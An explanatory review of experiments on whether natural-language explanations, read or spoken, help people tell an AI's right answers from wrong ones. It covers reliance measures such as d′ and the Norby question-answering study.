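# Do natural-language explanations help people decide when to trust a model's prediction, and does it matter whether they are read or heard?

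## What it means for an explanation to help someone decide when to trust

A natural-language explanation is a written or spoken statement that a computer system gives to support its answer. Search engines, chatbots and voice assistants all produce such explanations, and researchers run experiments to find out whether they help users. In a typical experiment, the user decides whether to accept or reject an answer. Suppose someone asks a voice assistant which city Australia's federal parliament first sat in, in 1901. The assistant answers "Canberra" and adds a sentence from an encyclopedia saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament. The sentence is true and comes from a respectable source, but the answer is wrong because parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927.

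A helpful explanation would lead the user to reject the assistant's wrong answers and accept its right ones. An explanation could also make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, or feel better about the assistant, without helping them decide when to trust it. This literature is hard to interpret largely because it includes experiments that do not distinguish between these effects.

### Trust, reliance and kinds of explanation

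Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as a user's attitude towards a system under uncertainty, and reliance as the observable behaviour of following or rejecting its advice. The two often occur together, but a driver who distrusts a navigation app may still follow it because she has no map.

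Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, as when the user accepts "Canberra". Under-reliance means rejecting a right answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Trust calibration is a looser term for how well a person's trust or reliance tracks whether the system is right.

The sentence about Canberra is an extractive explanation because the system copied it from a source document. A generated explanation, which many papers call "abstractive", is newly written by the model or, in some experiments, by a person standing in for it. A system can also state its confidence without giving a reason. That confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct.

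### Convincing without being faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Many explanations don't. A system that quotes a passage has usually scored many candidate passages and answers, and the quotation shows where the winning answer appears in the text but not why it outscored the others. Generated explanations can be even less faithful. A language model that writes a justification for "Canberra" produces text that fits the answer, but nothing guarantees that the text describes how the model chose that answer.

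According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier experiments showed that people who read long explanations in words tend to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias.

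An explanation can be useful without being faithful, though. If a question is about 1901 and the user notices that the quoted sentence is about the present day, the explanation has helped them, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Experiments in which people accept or reject answers measure this kind of usefulness, and a good result is not evidence that the explanation was faithful.

### Four outcomes and two rates

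Each decision to accept or reject an answer ends in one of four ways.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise the table. One is the share of right answers that the user accepts, *H*, and the other is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, *F*. The rejection rates follow by subtraction. If the model is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the user's share of correct decisions is

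*pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

Discrimination is how far *H* exceeds *F*. The standard way to measure it comes from signal detection theory, a method in the psychology of perception:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*).

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The subtraction is based on the idea that every answer gives the user some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so those for right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The user accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a personal threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version of the theory, in which the curves are equally wide and *d′* is the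 distance between their centres in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who merely becomes more willing to accept answers has lowered the threshold, which raises both rates but leaves *d′* unchanged.

The formula for *d′* fails when a user accepts every right answer, because z(100%) is infinite, so researchers adjust extreme rates away from 0% or 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses *d′* to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, adds half a response to the count and one to the total. With this correction, 20 acceptances out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

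In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure to people who receive advice from an AI. They pair it with an index of general readiness to accept, *c*, which is minus the average of the two z-scores, so negative values mean that the person leans towards accepting. Across ten datasets, people whose first judgement differed from the AI's switched to the AI's judgement in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which gives a small *d′* of about 0.43. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination in 16 conditions where the AI gave some form of explanation, although several of those explanations were heatmaps or highlighted words instead of sentences.

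### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

A user who sees answers without explanations might accept 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation could raise both rates by ten points. For comparison, the last row of the table below shows an explanation that raises acceptance of right answers by ten points and lowers acceptance of wrong ones by ten.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | *d′* | Correct decisions, model right 75% of the time | Correct decisions, model right 50% of the time |
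|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 67.5% | 65% |
| Both rates up ten points | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 72.5% | 65% |
| Right up ten, wrong down ten | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 77.5% | 75% |

With the model that is right 75% of the time, the user in the middle row makes five points more correct decisions than before, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanation had worked. With the model that is right half the time, the same change in behaviour gains nothing. When both rates rise by the same amount, the user's accuracy changes by that amount multiplied by (2*p* − 1), so it rises if the model is right more than half the time and falls if the model is right less than half the time. The gain comes from the model's accuracy, since a user who accepted every prediction from the better model without reading it would be right 75% of the time, which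 is more often than the user who had the explanation.

Discrimination hardly moves in the middle row, while *c* falls from −0.14 to −0.42, a clear shift towards accepting. (The small rise in *d′* reflects the curvature of the z-scale. Had discrimination stayed exactly fixed, acceptance of wrong answers would have reached about 52.5% instead of 50%.)

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. The experimenters chose the cars so that exactly 75% of the advice was right, and half of the participants also read worded explanations. The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change the experiment could not distinguish from chance. The odds of a correct decision were about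 16% higher with an explanation, which would usually count as a success. Mishra and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between the two. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference, and acceptance did rise slightly more for right advice. Still, even the best of the four groups made correct decisions only 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

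Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance is flawed because it doesn't separate two errors, misjudging how often the AI is right and failing to tell which cases to follow it on. This can lead to contradictory conclusions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed it too little, even though most of their errors may have come from accepting its wrong advice.

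Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information. Let *R* be the ideal decision-maker's expected score, *R*ₘ the best score that decision-maker could get by following the AI as often as the participant does, and *B* the participant's actual score. Then *R* − *R*ₘ is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *R*ₘ − *B* is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. They divide both losses by the most that a rational combination of person and AI could add over the better of the two alone. This is cleaner than counting accepted errors, but it requires a record of what each person would have answered unaided. Researchers can get that record when the task is to estimate the value of a car, but someone who asks an assistant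 a factual question often has no answer of their own.

### Why a stated confidence belongs in the comparison

A bare answer is an easy baseline for an explanation to beat, since almost any relevant cue might improve on no cue. A model can usually attach a probability to its answer easily, and "55% sure" after "Canberra" would have put the user on guard without an explanation to read or listen to. If an explanation beats the bare answer but only equals the number, the user has spent extra time without making a better decision than the number would have allowed. For this reason, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, compared explanations with calibrated confidence as well as with bare answers.

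A confidence score helps people decide which answers to reject only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 75% of the time and attaches "75%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score gives users no way to tell which answers are wrong. The mathematical analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests that, in some settings, people make better decisions with a less accurate AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones than with a more accurate AI whose confidence separates them poorly. When an explanation beats a confidence score, the result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how informative the score was.

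### Why ratings cannot stand in for decisions

People's answers about whether they trust a system, or found its explanations helpful, can be misleading, though they are much easier to collect than dozens of decisions from each person. Buçinca and colleagues showed people 24 pictures of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave a recommendation. It explained this with either a worded list of the ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of plates it classed as similar. The 65 people in this part of the experiment worked with each kind of explanation in turn.

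Sixty-five per cent of participants said they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 68% found that version more helpful. When the AI was right, the choice of explanation made no significant difference (81% correct decisions with the list, 78% with the pictures). When the AI was wrong, people decided correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the pictures, so they accepted 52% and 37% of its wrong recommendations, respectively. Anyone choosing between the designs by questionnaire would have picked the one with which people accepted more of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with a nearly identical set-up and got the same main results.

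The same paper casts doubt on another shortcut, the proxy task, in which people study the explanation and predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. When 183 people did the proxy task, the preference reversed, with 58% placing more trust in the AI that showed pictures. Accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation, so the weakness of the ingredient list did not show. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task makes people put more effort into the explanation, because they cannot do the task without attending to it, whereas people making a real decision may skim or ignore it. Thinking aloud also seems to affect the results. When 11 people did the real task while talking through their reasoning, 8 preferred the pictures, as most people had in the proxy task.

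Ratings are some guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which leaves over four-fifths of the variation in following the advice unexplained. Even a perfect correlation would not show how well people tell good advice from bad, because people can follow advice more often whatever their skill at judging it.

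### How researchers measure reliance now

The review by Raees and Papangelis gives a fair picture of current practice, though it includes only experiments with some objective measure of appropriate reliance. From 729 search results, they kept 22 papers, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. The most common objective measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 papers reported. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so the field has paid more attention to people accepting wrong predictions than to people rejecting correct ones.

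Ten of the papers take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, as in the table of four outcomes. Another ten follow a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues, who record the person's own answer first and look only at cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. "Relative AI reliance" is then the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects by adopting right advice, and "relative self-reliance" is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice. This method avoids counting coincidental agreement as reliance. The remaining two papers ask whether the technology's influence over the person was beneficial or harmful. Definitions of over-reliance also differ. One formula in the review counts it only when a person abandons a correct first answer, and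 divides by all cases of initial disagreement, so a figure of 20% in one paper may not be comparable to 20% in another.

Twenty of the 22 papers tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, and seven used a simulated AI. The measures come almost entirely from tasks with a fixed right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have barely begun to work out how to measure appropriate reliance on it. The four outcomes work well for a factual question with a short answer, but not for a page of mostly sound advice with one wrong paragraph, since a user may reasonably accept part of it.

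## An experiment in which explanations beat a confidence score

González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, found that people who heard an answer with a supporting sentence from Wikipedia were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who heard the answer with only the model's confidence as a percentage. Their paper is the published version of the 2020 preprint in which they argued for confidence as a baseline. As far as they knew, nobody had previously shown a statistically significant gain in appropriate reliance from natural-language explanations among non-experts.

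The "open-domain QA" in the title stands for open-domain question answering, which means answering factual questions from a large general collection of documents instead of from a passage the user supplies. Search engines and voice assistants both do this. Two earlier experiments had tested whether explanations help people use such systems.

### Two earlier experiments on question answering

In the trivia game Quizbowl, questions appear word by word, from obscure clues to easy ones, and players may interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave players a computer teammate that updated its guesses on screen as the clues appeared. Players saw various combinations of three aids: the top guesses with scores, similar passages from Wikipedia or old quiz questions, and highlighting of important words. In an analysis of 30 experts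 and 30 novices, the passages improved accuracy most for novices, while highlighting improved it most for experts. With the aids, novices interrupted about as early as experts but were right less often, and Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices trusted the computer too much.

The game provides little evidence about whether the aids helped players tell the computer's right guesses from its wrong ones. Systems like the one in the experiment had beaten top trivia players, so a novice could gain by copying the computer. The scores beside the guesses weren't probabilities, so the experiment didn't compare the passages with calibrated confidence.

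*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the later design. It showed 354 people questions with Wikipedia passages and a highlighted answer, told them that the system was wrong about half the time, and asked whether each answer was right. Accuracy was 67.5% in the group that saw only the answer highlighted, and 69.7% in the group that also saw the sentence around it highlighted. A third group, which also saw links between matching phrases, such as a pyramid's name in the question and "it" in the passage, reached 70.2%. Even this group accepted about half of the wrong answers. In *d′*, the three results are roughly 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3, so by that measure the links added nothing to the highlighted sentence.

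All three groups could read the whole passage, and the highlighting only drew their attention to parts of it, which may be why the gains were so small. Nobody saw a confidence score. A score would have misled people here, because Lamm and colleagues made the task hard by choosing right answers that the model had been too unsure to give and wrong answers that it had given. Comparing explanations with confidence scores required a different set of questions.

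### The model and its confidence score

González and colleagues took their questions from Natural Questions, a collection of anonymised Google searches whose answers human annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles. They used only questions with answers of fewer than six tokens (words or pieces of words).

The answers came from Dense Passage Retrieval, a retrieve-and-read system published in 2020 and the best available on these questions at the time. It works on Wikipedia cut into passages of 100 tokens. One neural network, *E*ᵩ, turns the question into a list of numbers, and another, *E*ₚ, does the same for every passage. The similarity of a question *q* and a passage *p* is the dot product of the two lists,

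sim(*q*, *p*) = *E*ᵩ(*q*) · *E*ₚ(*p*),

which means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding up the results. A third network, the reader, then scores the most similar passages and every stretch of text in them that could be the answer. González and colleagues multiplied the passage's score by the stretch's score and used the answer with the highest product. The passage that contained it supplied the explanation.

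To turn the model's scores into a usable confidence, they applied temperature scaling. If the candidate answers have raw scores *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the probability of answer *i* is

exp(*z*ᵢ/*t*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*t*),

where *t* is a single number fitted so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy as well as possible. Suppose three candidates have raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The top one gets a probability of 84% if *t* is 1 and 63% if *t* is 2. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a larger *t* tones them down without changing which answer comes first.

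### The task

Each condition had 75 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, and each worker took part in only one condition. In the five spoken conditions, workers listened to a synthetic-voiced assistant called Norby answer 40 questions and accepted or rejected each answer. They could replay the audio but had to listen before choosing. Each worker got one of three fixed batches of 40 questions, so every condition covered the same 120 questions, with 25 workers judging each one.

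Half the answers in every batch were wrong. Workers received $10 for taking part, gained 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one they accepted. Rejecting an answer did not change the bonus, and the total bonus could not end below zero. The experimenters told workers not to look anything up and monitored whether the task stayed in focus on their screens. They discarded each worker's first four answers as practice, following a rule they had registered in advance.

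Because half of the answers were right, a worker who accepted everything would score 50% and earn no bonus, and the formula for correct decisions becomes

accuracy = (*H* + 1 − *F*)/2, so *H* − *F* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Accuracy here therefore depends only on the gap between the two rates, and so does the bonus. Of the 36 answers that counted, 18 were right, so a worker's bonus on them was $2.70 × (*H* − *F*), with a floor at zero. González and colleagues report that bonuses showed the same pattern as accuracy, but this arithmetic made that almost inevitable, so the bonuses shouldn't count as separate evidence.

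### Five answers to one question

One of the questions was "How many seasons of Marco Polo are there?", about a Netflix series that ran for two seasons. The table shows what workers heard in each condition and the accuracy across all questions. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Condition | Norby's response | Correct decisions | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "The answer is, two." | 57.2% | 14 points |
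| Confidence | The answer, with 41% confidence | 68.1% | 36 points |
| Evidence sentence | The answer, the confidence, the title of the Wikipedia article, and a sentence from it about Netflix announcing in December 2016 that it had cancelled the series after two seasons | 75.6% | 51 points |
| Human-written summary | The answer, the confidence, the title, and a new sentence: Netflix cancelled the show after two seasons because it had lost $200 million | 71.3% | 43 points |
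| Paragraph | The answer, the confidence, the title, and the full passage, which also covers the loss, who took the decision, two actors who shared a role, and the series' origins at another network | 70.4% | 41 points |

González and colleagues compared the conditions with a regression that accounts for differences in workers' accuracy and questions' difficulty, and they corrected for the number of comparisons. All four of the fuller responses beat the bare answer. The evidence sentence also beat confidence, the summary and the paragraph, and if there were no real effect, differences this large would each arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments (*p* < 0.01). The summary was about three points ahead of confidence and the paragraph about two, but both leads were well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.9). In the introduction to the preprint, they wrote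 that all the spoken explanations outperformed confidence. That is true of the averages, but the tests support it only for the evidence sentence.

These *p*-values are probably somewhat too small. The regression assumes that a given kind of response helps equally on every question, but a quoted sentence may well help people on one question and mislead them on another. If so, the result depends more on which 120 questions were in the experiment than the regression accounts for.

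Workers accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard only a confidence score and 34% when they also heard the evidence sentence, a significant fall (*p* < 0.05). These rates and the accuracy figures imply that workers accepted about 76% of right answers with confidence alone and 85% with the sentence. *d′* was therefore about 1.0 with confidence alone and 1.5 with the sentence, though both values are approximate because they are calculated as if each group of 75 were one person. The sentence improved people's discrimination, and very little of the gain can have come from a greater readiness to accept answers, since overall acceptance rose only from 58% to 60%.

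The summary and the paragraph both raised acceptance of right answers compared with the confidence score, but neither detectably lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

The paragraph may have done poorly in speech because it takes a long time to listen to. The summary's result is harder to explain, because the summary was as short as the evidence sentence and the experimenters had expected it to do well. González and colleagues suggest that it packed in too much information for people to process in the time. Irrelevant details may also have been a problem, such as the $200 million loss in the *Marco Polo* example, which has no bearing on how many seasons there were. Norby also introduced the summary as something it had summarised and the sentence as evidence it had found, and listeners may give more weight to a quotation. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes. It also provides little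 evidence about text that a model generates, because the model could not write summaries, so the researchers wrote them by hand.

The main result did not show up in workers' ratings of how helpful the responses were. At least 80% found the responses helpful in the confidence condition and in all three spoken explanation conditions, with no real differences between these conditions. About half found the bare answer helpful. The ratings reflected the large gap between a confidence score and nothing, but not the smaller gap between a confidence score and a quoted sentence.

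### What misled people

Even with the best spoken explanation, people accepted about a third of the wrong answers. People were repeatedly misled on the same questions, about 30% of the set, which one annotator categorized.

In 60 to 65% of these cases, the evidence made the answer plausible without supporting it. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, Norby named Saint Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence and quoted a sentence about his birth name and his life as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar. The right answer was Saint William of Perth. The sentence doesn't mention adoption, but it shows that Anthony was a real saint, which seems to have been enough for many listeners to accept the answer. If the 37% was accurate, accepting would lose them about 4 cents on average, so these workers either ignored the number or gave the sentence more weight.

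Another 30 to 35% of cases involved word overlap between the question and the evidence. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, Norby answered 30, with 60% confidence. The quoted sentence gave 30 as the total for the National and American Leagues together, with 15 teams in each. The explanation contained the correct answer, but the start of the sentence matched the question so closely that many people thought it confirmed Norby's answer. The confidence score didn't help, because 60% makes accepting the answer look like the better choice.

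In the preprint, González and colleagues list a third kind of error, which made up 3 to 5% of the total and does not appear in the published paper. For example, when asked where the longest bone in the body is found, Norby answered "femur", which is the bone's name, not its location. People who accepted the answer may have been judging the question they expected to hear.

The analysis shows where people went wrong but not whether the explanations caused their mistakes. It covers only the conditions with explanations, and people who heard a confidence score alone accepted even more wrong answers. Some of these questions would have misled people anyway. On others, the quoted sentence may have made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and the overall fall from 40% to 34% could hide many such cases. Comparing the sentence with the confidence score on each question would show where the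 explanations did harm.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a later question-answering experiment with 136 people, gives a reason to expect such cases. An explanation that supports an answer well can lower people's performance when the answer is wrong. In that experiment, higher ratings for trust in the AI and for the helpfulness of its explanations were associated with worse performance.

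### Why evidence helped here

Other experiments, on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school exam questions, had found no benefit from explanations over a confidence score. González and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer and would need time to find it, whereas someone judging a review can just read it. A single good passage can also be enough to answer a factual question but not to judge the tone of a review, because a sentence praising the smell of a dish may come just before one about how awful it tasted. In the preprint, they put more weight on whether an explanation gives the user new information. An explanation of a factual answer does, whereas highlighting in a review marks words already in view.

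*Marco Polo* is an example. At 41% confidence, a worker going by the number alone should reject the answer, since accepting would lose nearly 3 cents on average. But the answer is right, and a sentence about Netflix cancelling the series after two seasons is enough to show it. The small gains in *QED* are also consistent with this account, because everyone in that experiment had the passage from the start.

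*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns this into a general theory. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer, whether or not it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Their main example is a maze, where finding a way through takes a long search but checking a path that someone has drawn takes moments. They tabulate 29 tests of explanations and judge that five allowed this kind of checking, including the Quizbowl and 2021 experiments. In their table, those five are the only clear cases in which people and AI together did better than either alone.

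The theory is persuasive, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Fok and Weld classified explanations in experiments whose results were already published, so knowing the results could have influenced their classifications. The 2021 experiment also fits poorly in the table, because it had no condition in which people answered the questions without the AI, and a worker who rejected Norby's answer did not have to supply another. It shows that people became better at judging answers, but not that people and the model together produced better ones.

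Checking may also be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. Fok and Weld point out that if the path drawn through a maze is blocked, there may still be another way through. Likewise, a quoted sentence that doesn't mention adoption neither confirms nor rules out Saint Anthony as the answer. A model can find the right answer in an unhelpful passage, and the 2021 experiment left such cases out.

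### How the choice of questions favoured explanations

Before drawing the 120 questions, González and colleagues manually removed ambiguous ones, such as one asking when *King Kong* came out without specifying which film. They also removed questions with faulty reference answers and questions where the model's answer was correct but had been marked wrong because it was worded differently. Removing these makes the scoring fairer and gives no obvious advantage to any condition.

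They also removed questions that the model had answered correctly but with irrelevant evidence. In one example they give, the model correctly named Oscar Nuñez as the actor who plays Oscar in *The Office*, but the evidence described him only as a Cuban-American actor and comedian. Removing these questions favours explanations, because if every right answer comes with supporting evidence, a listener can safely reject any answer whose evidence does not support it. In ordinary use, doing this would lead people to reject some right answers.

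Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, measured how irrelevant evidence affects whether people accept a model's answers. They used questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, such as which non-Swedish actress starred in a particular film. The model answered Alicia Vikander, and the article about the film does not mention that she is Swedish. Everyone saw the passage containing the answer. One group also saw a second passage with each question, which sometimes supplied the missing fact and sometimes was on topic but didn't help. This group accepted 93% of right answers when the second passage was useful and 74% when it wasn't. It accepted 53% and 60% of wrong answers, respectively, a difference that could be chance. In a comparison between separate groups, always having the useful passage cut acceptance of wrong answers from 61% to 47% without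 changing acceptance of right answers. Useful evidence therefore helped people catch errors, much as it did in 2021, but irrelevant evidence made them doubt right answers.

How much the filter affected the 2021 result depends on how many questions it removed. González and colleagues don't give a number and say only that the model "sometimes" found the right answer in the wrong context. As a rough estimate, suppose the questions had stayed in and irrelevant evidence had lowered acceptance of right answers by 19 points, as it did for Goyal and colleagues. Even if a third of right answers had come with irrelevant evidence, accuracy with the evidence sentence would have fallen by only about 3 points, less than half of its 7.5-point lead over confidence. Under the harsher assumption that people would have accepted these answers no more often than wrong ones, 34% of the time, the lead would disappear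 once about 29% of right answers had irrelevant evidence. The filter very likely exaggerates the benefit of the sentence, but it could account for the whole benefit only if it removed a large share of right answers.

Another rule worked against the simpler conditions. González and colleagues dropped questions where the answer was of the wrong type, such as a place given in reply to a question about a date. Anyone can spot that kind of error from the bare answer. With those questions back in, accuracy would probably have been higher in every condition and the gaps between conditions smaller. (The femur question looks like one that slipped through.)

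The even split between right and wrong answers makes the result easy to interpret but is unlike most real use. If workers had kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 75% of the time, they would have decided correctly 72% of the time with the confidence score and 80% with the sentence, compared with 75% for accepting everything. With a model that was right 90% of the time, they would have reached 83% with the sentence, compared with 90% for accepting everything. These figures are only illustrative, because people would surely accept more answers from a better model. Still, the more accurate the model, the fewer right answers people can reject while catching its errors if they are to do better than accepting everything.

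### Comparisons that are missing

The spoken explanations included the model's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article, so the 7.5-point lead measures the combined effect of adding a title and a sentence to the confidence score. The title alone may help. A listener who hears "Marco Polo (TV series)" knows that the model found the programme and not the explorer. No group heard the confidence and the title without a passage, so the experiment can't separate the title's effect from that of the text.

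It is also unclear how good the confidence score was. González and colleagues show how calibration changed the model's scores, but they don't report how well those scores separated right answers from wrong ones among the 120 questions. Selecting questions so that half of the answers were right could also have upset the calibration, since a percentage that is accurate across all questions need not be accurate for a chosen subset. It would help to know the accuracy of a rule that accepts every answer with more than 50% confidence, the point at which accepting becomes worthwhile. If that rule was 80% accurate, workers used a good score poorly, and teaching them the rule might have helped more than quoting Wikipedia. If it was 65% accurate, the score was weak and the quoted sentence could beat it easily.

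The preprint and the published paper differ on one of the five hypotheses that González and colleagues say they registered in advance. In the preprint, they predict that the human-written summary will help people more than confidence alone, but in the published paper they predict that it will help more than the evidence sentence. The results supported neither prediction, and the evidence sentence did significantly better than the summary. Only one wording can match the registration, so the findings about the summary warrant some caution. The prediction that the evidence sentence would beat confidence alone is the same in both versions.

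The preprint also has a section on limitations that the published paper lacks. Workers judged other people's questions and could not check an answer elsewhere, as real users often can. They lost nothing by rejecting an answer, whereas someone who rejects an assistant's answer at home has to search again or go without. González and colleagues note that a more realistic design would include that time and effort in the payoffs. Penalizing rejection would presumably make people more willing to accept doubtful answers, with or without an explanation.

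The largest gap in the experiment is that nobody read a bare answer or a confidence score. Two further groups read the evidence sentence or the paragraph instead of hearing it, and González and colleagues report that explanations beat confidence scores in that form too. But they compared people who read an explanation with people who heard a confidence score, which mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of reading. People might make better use of a percentage when they read it than when they hear it, in which case the advantage of written explanations would be smaller than the paper suggests.

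## Prediction tasks in which explanations mostly raised acceptance

A quoted sentence helped people judge factual answers better than a confidence score did. In most experiments on other tasks, however, explanations led people to accept more of an AI's predictions, including wrong ones, and their decisions were about as accurate as with a confidence score or a bare prediction. One of the largest of these experiments, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), used confidence as the baseline.

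### Reviews and law-school questions

Several earlier papers had reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those experiments was far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51.1% for people alone, 87.0% for the AI alone, and 74.6% for people advised by the AI. People could therefore have become more accurate just by accepting more predictions. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose items on which people and the AI did about equally well. They wanted to know whether explanations could produce complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

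The study recruited 1,626 workers on Mechanical Turk for three tasks, and about 100 people remained in each condition after screening. In two of the tasks, people decided whether 50 reviews, of beers or of books, were mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people in a pilot had scored 87% on beers and 85% on books without help. The third task used 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI got 65% right, compared with 67% for people in a pilot. Workers earned money for every correct decision. On the reviews, they also earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

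One group worked without the AI, and another saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. The remaining groups saw both, plus an explanation. Some explanations covered only the predicted answer, and others covered the two most likely answers. A third, "adaptive" design explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't, to encourage doubt when it was most useful.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. Either an algorithm picked the words that most influenced the AI, or a researcher picked a convincing phrase by hand. For the law-school questions, the explanations were arguments of up to two sentences. The researchers condensed the book's explanations of the right answers and wrote supporting arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and length.

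On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, people who saw the AI's confidence score 89%, and people who also saw the AI's highlighting for its predicted answer 88%. The one-point difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The difference was also not significant for book reviews (*p* = 0.22) or law-school questions (*p* = 0.64), and the more elaborate designs did no better. People and AI together achieved complementary performance on all three tasks even when people saw only the confidence score.

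Explanations changed people's behaviour in ways the averages don't show. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation of the predicted answer did about 5% better than the confidence group when the AI was wrong. Without help, most people correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong, so its mistakes may have been obvious enough to make people wary.

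The evidence for increased acceptance is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven law-school questions, so a few unusual items could have produced the pattern in any one task. Bansal and colleagues report no significance tests for right and wrong predictions separately.

### Why the confidence score was hard to beat

The confidence score in this experiment was a good one. To build the adaptive design, Bansal and colleagues split each set of reviews at the AI's median confidence, which was about 89%. In both sets, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above that point and 18 of the 25 below it. Suppose someone had accepted every prediction above the median and judged the other reviews alone, with the 82% accuracy of unaided people on beer reviews. They would have been right 89% of the time, which is what the confidence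 group achieved. (This is generous, since reviews that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too.)

Some workers described doing something similar. Of the 409 comments the researchers analysed, 90 mentioned using the confidence score, and about a quarter of those gave an explicit cut-off, such as trusting the AI above 85%. Only 17 people described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlighting to skim the reviews faster.

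The quality of the confidence score in the question-answering experiment is unknown, so the two experiments may disagree partly because one had a better score as its baseline. The explanations also differed. Unlike a sentence quoted from Wikipedia, highlighting in a review gave people no new information. The arguments for law-school answers were new text, but the researchers had written one for every option, so a wrong prediction came with an argument as well written as a right one. People who could not solve the question themselves would have had trouble finding the flaw.

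Better-chosen highlighting didn't improve accuracy either. On the beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's assistance useful with the hand-picked adaptive highlighting, compared with 57% for the confidence score. The adaptive design did make people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But most low-confidence predictions were still right, so doubting them in general could lose as many correct decisions as it gained.

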